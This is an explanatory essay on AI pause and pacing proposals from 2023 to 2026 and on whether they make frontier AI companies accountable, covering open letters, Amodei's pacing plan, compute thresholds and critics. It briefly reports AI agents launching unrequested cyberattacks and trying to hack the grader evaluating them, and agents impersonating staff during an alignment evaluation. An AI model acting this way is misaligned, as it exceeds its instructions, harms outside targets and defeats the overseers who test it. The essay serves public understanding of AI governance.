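# AI pause proposals and the accountability of AI companies

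## What pause proposals ask, and of whom

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have called for work on the most capable AI systems to pause or slow down. Most argue that AI is improving faster than people are learning to understand and control it, and that safety research and government need time to catch up. Some proposals would have companies stop developing new systems, while others would let them continue more slowly. One group asks only that governments prepare ways to slow development in case they are needed.

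Most of these proposals concern training, the stage in which a company builds an AI model by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips. A *pause* means halting the training of AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. People often call both a "slowdown", which is unhelpful because only a pause commits a company to stopping anything.

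A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system, such as a hospital that reads scans with software it bought or an employer that sorts job applications with AI. A company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and deploys them in ChatGPT.

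### What it means to hold a company accountable

"Accountability" is a looser word than any of these, and people tend to use it as praise. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that can be checked. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a specific body, which he calls a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

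Scholars disagree about that third part, and some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is merely handing over information. The consequences can include a forced resignation or a ruined public image as well as legal penalties such as fines and damages. The body that judges can also leave the punishment to another body, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. Transparency alone is not enough. A company that publishes a safety report for the general public has given useful material to any interested forum, but it has not yet had to answer to one.

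Bovens was writing about officials and public bodies in the European Union, but extending the definition to private companies seems a small and natural step. Bovens already counts courts as forums, and a company can be called before a court, a regulator or a legislative committee as readily as a ministry can.

Accountability in this sense means answering for something already done. A duty to act carefully in future is different, although the same law often contains both. A speed limit, for example, governs how people drive from now on, but holding a driver to account for hitting a pedestrian last week requires somebody to bring that driver before a court. The limit also creates accountability for speeding if the police can catch and fine people who break it. A rule that nobody can check, and that has no penalty for breaking it, creates no accountability, however strict its wording. Bovens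 also granted that accountability is partly about prevention, presumably because an actor that expects questions later will take more care now.

### The open letter of March 2023

The first pause proposal to draw wide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology. The Institute published it on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and by early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

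The signatories asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

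The open letter's call to "all AI labs" applied in practice to "a very small pool of actors", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later. The pause would not cover AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. The Institute also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. It suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, and pausing runs above some threshold.

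"Pause Giant AI Experiments" says little about enforcement. The signatories named nobody to verify the pause, no particular government to impose the moratorium, and no penalty for a lab that carried on. No moratorium followed. The signatories also insisted that decisions about where AI is heading should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", yet they addressed their first request to those same leaders.

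### The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

The Institute's next big initiative, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law reported on 22 October 2025 that the signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

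Signatories did not fully agree on what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. By the definition above, it is a pause, and potentially a very long one, because it would end when conditions are met rather than on a set date.

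The sentence is not addressed to anyone. A short preamble mentions that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade, so it is clear enough that they would have to stop that work. Governments would presumably impose the prohibition, but the signatories did not specify which governments, how an inspector could tell that a model in training would become superintelligent, or who would decide whether the public had come to support building it. Public support is a demanding condition. Hardin reported that in a US poll the Institute released alongside the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

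### The employees' statement of July 2026

By mid-2026, AI companies were discussing a slowdown themselves. Anthropic's in-house institute raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent one.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, followed a month later. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, and the official endorsement of Anthropic and OpenAI. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

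The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories feared that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and pointed out that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

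As Stan noted, the employees wanted it to be possible to pause or slow AI later, but did not ask anybody to do so now. Taken literally, their request therefore gives companies nothing to comply with. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment beneath *Pacing the Frontier*. He hoped that labs would start designing mechanisms for doing this voluntarily, before the government got involved.

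### Amodei's essay of September 2026 and the replies

In January 2026, Amodei still held that slowing AI development was basically impossible, because autocracies would press on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own next generation. The second was what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could do a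 great deal.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
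3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as anybody can verify compliance.

Under pacing, as Amodei describes it, companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so it is not a pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. In his view, studying them for that purpose was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

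Three rivals answered within the day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to let evaluators in on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI and who had signed the 2023 letter, replied only "Dario is right" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as also having agreed publicly. Altman made a specific promise, but Musk's reply does not commit xAI to anything that anyone could later check.

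Altman soon explained what the agreement covered. He wrote that AI progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against the idea of a coordinated slowdown, even though the chief scientist of Meta AI had signed the employees' statement in July. In September, none of the plan's three steps, as Amodei summarised them, penalised a company for such a refusal. Legislation could change that, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for it in November.

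### Who must slow down, and who must answer

| Proposal | Addressee | What would slow or stop | Who would enforce it | A company that does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | All AI labs; governments if the labs fail to act | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | The labs themselves; failing that, governments, through a moratorium | No penalty in the text |
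| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Nobody by name | Development of superintelligence, until both conditions hold | Not specified; a prohibition implies governments | No penalty in the text |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government | Nothing yet; the aim is an option to slow automated AI development later | Nobody yet; an international effort would build the tools | The question does not arise, because no company has a duty |
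| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Frontier developers; the US and other democratic governments | The growth of capabilities, while training continues | Outside evaluators would check; governments would require participation and support coordination | No penalty in the three-step summary |

Only the 2023 signatories addressed the developers first. The others addressed a government, companies and governments together, or nobody. But in every row, the few companies that train the most capable models would have to slow down. None of the requests applies to hospitals or employers that only use a system.

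The last column is nearly empty, partly because of the format. Readers can't reasonably expect an open letter to list fines, especially when its one sentence had to suit signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. But possible consequences are one of the three parts of accountability, and the proposals mostly leave them for someone else to supply. Amodei's evaluators come nearest to a forum in Bovens's sense, since they could examine a company from the inside and report what they found.

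Suppose a government had imposed the pause in 2023, with heavy fines for any lab that trained a model above the threshold. The fines would have made labs accountable only for breaking the pause. A lab that complied could have kept selling GPT-4, because the pause did not cover products already on the market, and anyone GPT-4 had harmed would have had the same claim against the company as before. Conversely, a court can order a developer to pay for harm done by its last model without slowing its training of the next one.

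A proposal can name developers as the ones who must slow down without making them answer for any harm. The 2023 letter lists "liability for AI-caused harm" separately from the pause, among the governance measures that developers and policymakers should work on in parallel. The declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* also asks for both. Its principles include a prohibition on superintelligence, and the pledge that supporters sign calls for holding powerful AI companies accountable.

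In the swarm incident, the two questions are separate. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, which is probably good advice about how to build the next model. But a developer could follow that advice fully without settling whether OpenAI has to explain the attacks to anyone with the power to judge them, or what it might have to pay or change as a result.

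## Why pause proposals target developers

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so anyone who wants that training to stop has few people to ask. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The firms' leaders fit around one White House table, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Critics of the industry also describe a small group of companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued against letting Amodei set the pace, but agreed that "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" are in a harmful race.

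Few companies can develop competitive AI models because computing is so expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Some of that money presumably went on answering customers' queries, but a newcomer would still have to spend heavily before it had a competitive model to sell. Data and algorithms matter too, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats the growth of computing as the key to AI progress, which makes it an obvious thing to restrict.

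Training on this scale is also hard to hide. A developer needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, a building to hold them and enough electricity to run them. Outsiders can estimate the size of such sites even in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government could inspect every site of that size on its territory, but it could not inspect every employer, hospital and hobbyist who uses the models.

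### The case for acting during training

The argument for regulating developers during training is that, for some harms, acting later would be too late or there would be nobody to regulate. Convenience would be a poor reason to regulate developers if the danger arose elsewhere.

A general-purpose model has no single use that a regulator could write rules for. The same model can summarise a contract, suggest a diagnosis, sort job applications and find a security hole in software. Governments already have regulators for medicine and employment, who can set rules for AI in those fields. But no such regulator oversees a person who wants help with a cyberattack. Whether that person succeeds depends on the safeguards that developers build in and how they test them, as Amodei argued in November. The case for targeting developers is weaker for ordinary mistakes. A developer can do little about a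 hospital that relies too much on its model, and may not know that the hospital uses it for diagnosis.

Timing also matters, because a company cannot always withdraw a model. A trained model consists of its *weights*, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets customers send queries, it can withdraw the model within hours. If it publishes them, which makes the model *open-weight*, anyone can download a copy, run it on their own machines and train the safeguards out of it. The company cannot recall those copies, or weights that somebody steals. Anyone who wants to prevent misuse of an open-weight model therefore has to act before its release.

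Some feared harms could occur before a model is released. Companies use their newest models internally to write code and help build the next generation, and a model can do damage while it is still being tested. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, the agents also tried to hack into the "grader", the system that was evaluating their performance, according to Amodei. In a smaller incident in October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation (a test of whether models behave as intended) involving a company called Trajectory Labs. The agents did not access any private data. Rules about selling or using AI products would do little about such incidents, which is presumably why Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine the training process as well as the finished model.

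Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this reasoning furthest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. They argue that development must halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control every use of it. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so they would set the limit low, even though this would block some harmless models.

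Amodei accepts much of this but still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and developers can hold a model back if something looks wrong. The two sides mostly disagree about whether developers would notice a problem in time. If they would, inspections and a power to block particular training runs might be enough. Otherwise, no training run would be safe to start. A person can therefore accept the case for regulating AI at the point of training without accepting the case for a pause.

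### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

If the heads of these companies think AI is moving too fast, they could simply slow down. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose between pacing and racing. The numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, counting safety as well as profit. They are invented, and the basic result depends only on their order.

| | B paces | B races |
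|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, even though they would each get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

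This can happen even if neither company is reckless. A might want the lead because it thinks B would be careless with it. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that xAI joined the race because it would happen with or without him. They call the situation a collective action problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment beneath *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

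This is why developers ask for coordination. A joint promise is not enough, because if B keeps its promise to pace, A can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own. The payoffs have to change. Suppose a government imposes a penalty worth 3 on any company that races. Racing against a pacing rival now brings 1 instead of 4, and racing against a racing rival brings −1 instead of 2. Pacing still brings 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so each company does better by pacing, whatever the other does. Liability for harm could work in a similar way, if racing makes expensive harm more likely.

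With a penalty of only 1.5, each company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A company that expects its rival to pace gets 3 by pacing and 2.5 by racing, so it paces. A company that expects its rival to race gets 0 by pacing and 0.5 by racing, so it races too. In *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (Collins, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security firm, seems to describe this situation when he says that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will do it too. That belief would not help in the original table, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pace.

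The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, a penalty of 3 deters about as well as a penalty of 1.5 that is certain to be imposed. Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of detection.

The table leaves out that real companies choose repeatedly, so a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to stop pacing tomorrow. It would gain 1 once (4 instead of 3) and then lose 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each round matters at least half as much as the one before, cheating brings no net gain, even without a government. But this requires that companies can see what the others are doing and that there are later rounds. A company that expects AI to start building better AI might think that one good lead would decide the outcome and make later rounds irrelevant.

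Amodei also disputes that the more careful company always loses. According to the November essay, Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". This account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, and the approach probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. Limits on speed require a large sacrifice, and for those Amodei asks for coordination, as others do.

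### How a compute threshold works

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute suggested drawing a line at some total amount of computation in a training run. Such a line is called a *compute threshold*. Computation is counted in single arithmetic operations, such as one addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every weight in the model and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs roughly 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer can calculate this total before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran.

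That model's training compute would fall between two legal thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although its developer can argue that it is an exception. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 and requires the developer to meet safety and transparency duties. Neither law limits how large a model anyone may train. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24.

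An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that rate, the thresholds in terms of H100s are roughly as follows.

| Threshold | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (Scher and colleagues) | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | Ban | 5 years | 3 days |
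| 10^25 (EU) | Presumption of systemic risk | 50 years | 1 month |
| 10^26 (California) | Duties for the developer | 500 years | 9–10 months |

A university with 16 chips could not realistically reach either legal threshold, while a large developer could easily pass both. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Running together at the same 40% utilization, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half.

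Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as researchers find better algorithms. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in about two years. Developers were an attractive target because only a few companies were above the compute threshold, but a regulator has to keep lowering that threshold to cover equally capable models, which brings in more and smaller developers each year.

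Progress can also be sudden. According to the same research, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, and a threshold on training does not count that computation.

### Capping the technology instead of the company

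A rule can also apply to the training run or the chips, no matter who owns them. Such a rule would cover a government laboratory or a company that nobody had heard of when the rule was written. MIRI supports this approach in its *Summary* (2026) because it believes that catastrophe would probably follow if "anyone, anywhere" built superhuman AI using present methods, so stopping the six best-known firms would not be enough.

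A draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition open to all other countries. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. As the table shows, that limit fits the thresholds fairly well. Someone with 16 hidden chips would need about five years to complete a banned run, though they could pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks.

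Existing models could keep running, and the coalition would make exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. If algorithms kept improving, home computers could eventually train dangerous models, and no government could decently monitor them all. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could rely on interviews and whistleblowers. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, if those failed, other measures to disrupt its work.

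Other drafts use similar tools. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is intended only as an illustration, written by people who say they are not policymakers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence".

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that governments could abuse a system that monitors chips and researchers. They answer that racing would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that could last for decades. But a reader who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand will find the plan far out of proportion. Scher and colleagues say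 that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, and they concede that the political will for their plan does not exist.

Chip controls do not have to come with a shared halt. Amodei would withhold chips from China to stay ahead. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). MIRI would also withhold chips, but mainly from countries that stayed outside the agreement, and it wants China as one of the two founding members.

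### What a halt at the largest developers would miss

If the best-known American developers all stopped training, people would still have open-weight models, which are not far behind. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model on a measure of cyber capabilities in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If Z.ai kept up its pace, a six-month halt like the one requested in the 2023 letter would let it roughly catch up. Smaller open models spread even further, and the best ones that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

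Companies that make open-weight models are developers too, so a compute threshold can cover them if it is low enough and their government enforces it. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 training operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, according to Scher and colleagues. Both are above the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban but below the European threshold and well below California's.

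*Distillation* makes it easier to stay under thresholds. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had openly trained on answers from its own model, R1. A company can forbid outsiders from distilling its models and close suspicious accounts, but it cannot do that once it has published the weights. Still, imitators need a stronger model to copy, so halting the strongest models would probably slow them down too, which supports the case for targeting developers.

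Companies outside the agreement could also catch up with those that pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote beneath *Pacing the Frontier* that the idea "works only if it is done internationally". But catching up with a rival that has stopped is easier than overtaking it, and the small size of Huawei's Horinger site suggests that a shortage of computing power could hold Chinese developers back. The six-month estimate therefore gives more reason to doubt that one country can pause for long than to expect that it would lose the race for good.

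During a pause, falling costs would continue to spread the capabilities that leading developers had already built. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

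That example is steeper than the average because prices drop fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Other researchers' estimates differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Even at fivefold a year, a capability that costs $1,000 to use today would cost $40 in two years.

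These are all costs of running a model. The cost of training one to a given level falls more slowly, roughly threefold a year by the figure Scher and colleagues cite, so the 13-fold figure does not mean that individuals will soon be able to build a frontier model. It matters because a pause on large training runs would not stop the capabilities of 2026 from becoming cheap enough for almost anyone to use, including people who want to run a great many agents at once. Developers could still train smaller, more efficient models below the threshold. A pause might slow the fall in prices, but only a research ban like the one MIRI proposes would target the improvements behind it.

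### China's response to the calls of 2026

A worldwide slowdown needs China's participation, as Amodei acknowledged in September. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development instead, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that the state-run newspaper Global Times had dismissed Amodei's essay in an editorial the day before Guo spoke.

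Beijing was objecting to a proposal to slow down AI development while keeping chips from China. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In the payoff table, each player gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. But a country that expects to stay behind might value pacing together at only 1. It would then have no reason to want the deal, however well inspectors could verify it. Scher and colleagues at least offer China an equal place, though the United States would have to give up its lead.

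Washington was hardly keener. The day before Guo spoke, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Chinese officials did not deny that AI is risky. Castillo and Chan noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Later in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts still thought such steps important. An incident channel could help if a swarm of agents from one country attacked computers in the other, but it does not limit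 anybody's training. In November Amodei applauded the channel but still wanted to maintain export controls.

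## The argument that debating speed diverts attention from responsibility

Slowing a company down and holding it to account are separate demands, but some critics think that the two conflict. In their view, the debate about how fast AI should advance protects AI companies and their leaders from having to answer for anything. This *diversion argument* has four steps:

1. Public attention and legislators' time are limited, so time spent on the speed of AI is time taken from deciding who must answer for the harm it does.
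2. Talk of speed makes AI sound like a force that advances by itself, leaving people to choose only the pace.
3. In fact, identifiable people decided to build each AI system and to release it.
4. The debate about speed therefore shields those people from responsibility.

Hardly anyone disputes step 3. The argument depends mainly on the claims about limited attention and about language, and either could be true without the other. A Senate committee that spends an afternoon on compute thresholds may have no time left to question an executive about a faulty product, even though every senator knows who built it. A committee with unlimited time might still never call the executive if its members had come to think of AI as something nobody is responsible for, like the weather.

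The claim about limited attention also depends on the unstated assumption that the committee would otherwise have spent the afternoon on responsibility. If it would have discussed farm subsidies instead, the debate about speed took no time away from accountability.

The argument does not require anyone to be acting in bad faith. A chief executive who sincerely fears catastrophe could start a debate that happens to protect the company. Some critics also allege bad faith, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

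### Two replies to the 2023 letter

The signatories of the 2023 open letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. On 31 March 2023 they published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the DAIR Institute, which studies the harm AI does.

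Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the people and corporations deploying AI are already causing harm through the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They described the race to build larger systems as the result of decisions people make for profit, "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," a comment reprinted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

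Gebru and colleagues made most of the diversion argument in their statement. They called fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse a dangerous distraction. They also objected to language that makes software sound like a person, because it leads people to trust the software too much and to hold it responsible when, in their view, the responsibility belongs to its builders.

They agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media and its view that unelected tech leaders should not decide where AI is heading. But they didn't want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to decide either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

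Gebru and colleagues asked instead for regulation. Coldewey (2023) reported in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* that they wanted companies to disclose their training data and model design, and builders to be accountable for their products' outputs. By Bovens's definition, the disclosure would only supply material to a forum. Accountability for outputs would go further, but they named no court or regulator to judge the builders and no penalty. On that point, their statement is about as incomplete as the letter they criticised.

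Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, made a more practical case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They matched each danger in the letter with a problem that already existed. They worried less about the floods of propaganda the signatories feared than about people relying on careless AI output, and noted that the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with an automated tool. They answered the signatories' question about whether machines should take all the jobs by pointing out that companies were already using artists' work without paying for it, and that workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour.

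They then made their strongest objection to a pause as a remedy: "Pausing new AI development does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models." This is plainly right, but it shows only that a pause is insufficient. They also argued that "feel-good interventions" like a pause distract from harder debates, such as whether to tax AI companies and spend the money on the arts.

A problem with this argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor also said the political will even to consider such a tax was lacking. If legislators would not have considered the tax anyway, the pause letter did not displace it from their agenda.

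The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident made parts of both replies harder to defend. Gebru and colleagues had called powerful digital minds imaginary, and Narayanan and Kapoor had classed loss of control as a speculative harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought containment was hopeless because language models were so cheap to build. That argument still holds for copying and running existing models, but not for training frontier models, which costs billions. They were right to expect new risks from connecting models to tools and other software, and to warn that such systems could take harmful actions in the real world. The point about redress still stands, because somebody decided to build and run the agents of 2026.

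Narayanan went further in a tweet that Techdirt quoted. He granted that the long-term concerns were valid, but wrote that they had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". The evidence for such a strategy behind the 2023 letter is thin. Elon Musk signed it, and PC Gamer noted that his foundation had been the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. But Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms, and a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have hit OpenAI first, so it would have been a strange way to protect the company with the most to answer for.

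Other critics at the time cared more about who was speaking. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. An editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, complained that doomsday talk lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Extending a hearing on catastrophic risk from two hours to ten would not answer this complaint if only chief executives testified.

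The Nature editors concluded that fearmongering about existential risk is not constructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, objected to critics who want to push the subject aside or into the distant future. If attention is scarce, the objection has some force, because a campaign to stop people discussing extinction also moves attention from one harm to another. Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely and how bad each harm is, which the scarcity of attention cannot settle.

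### Khan and the critics of 2026

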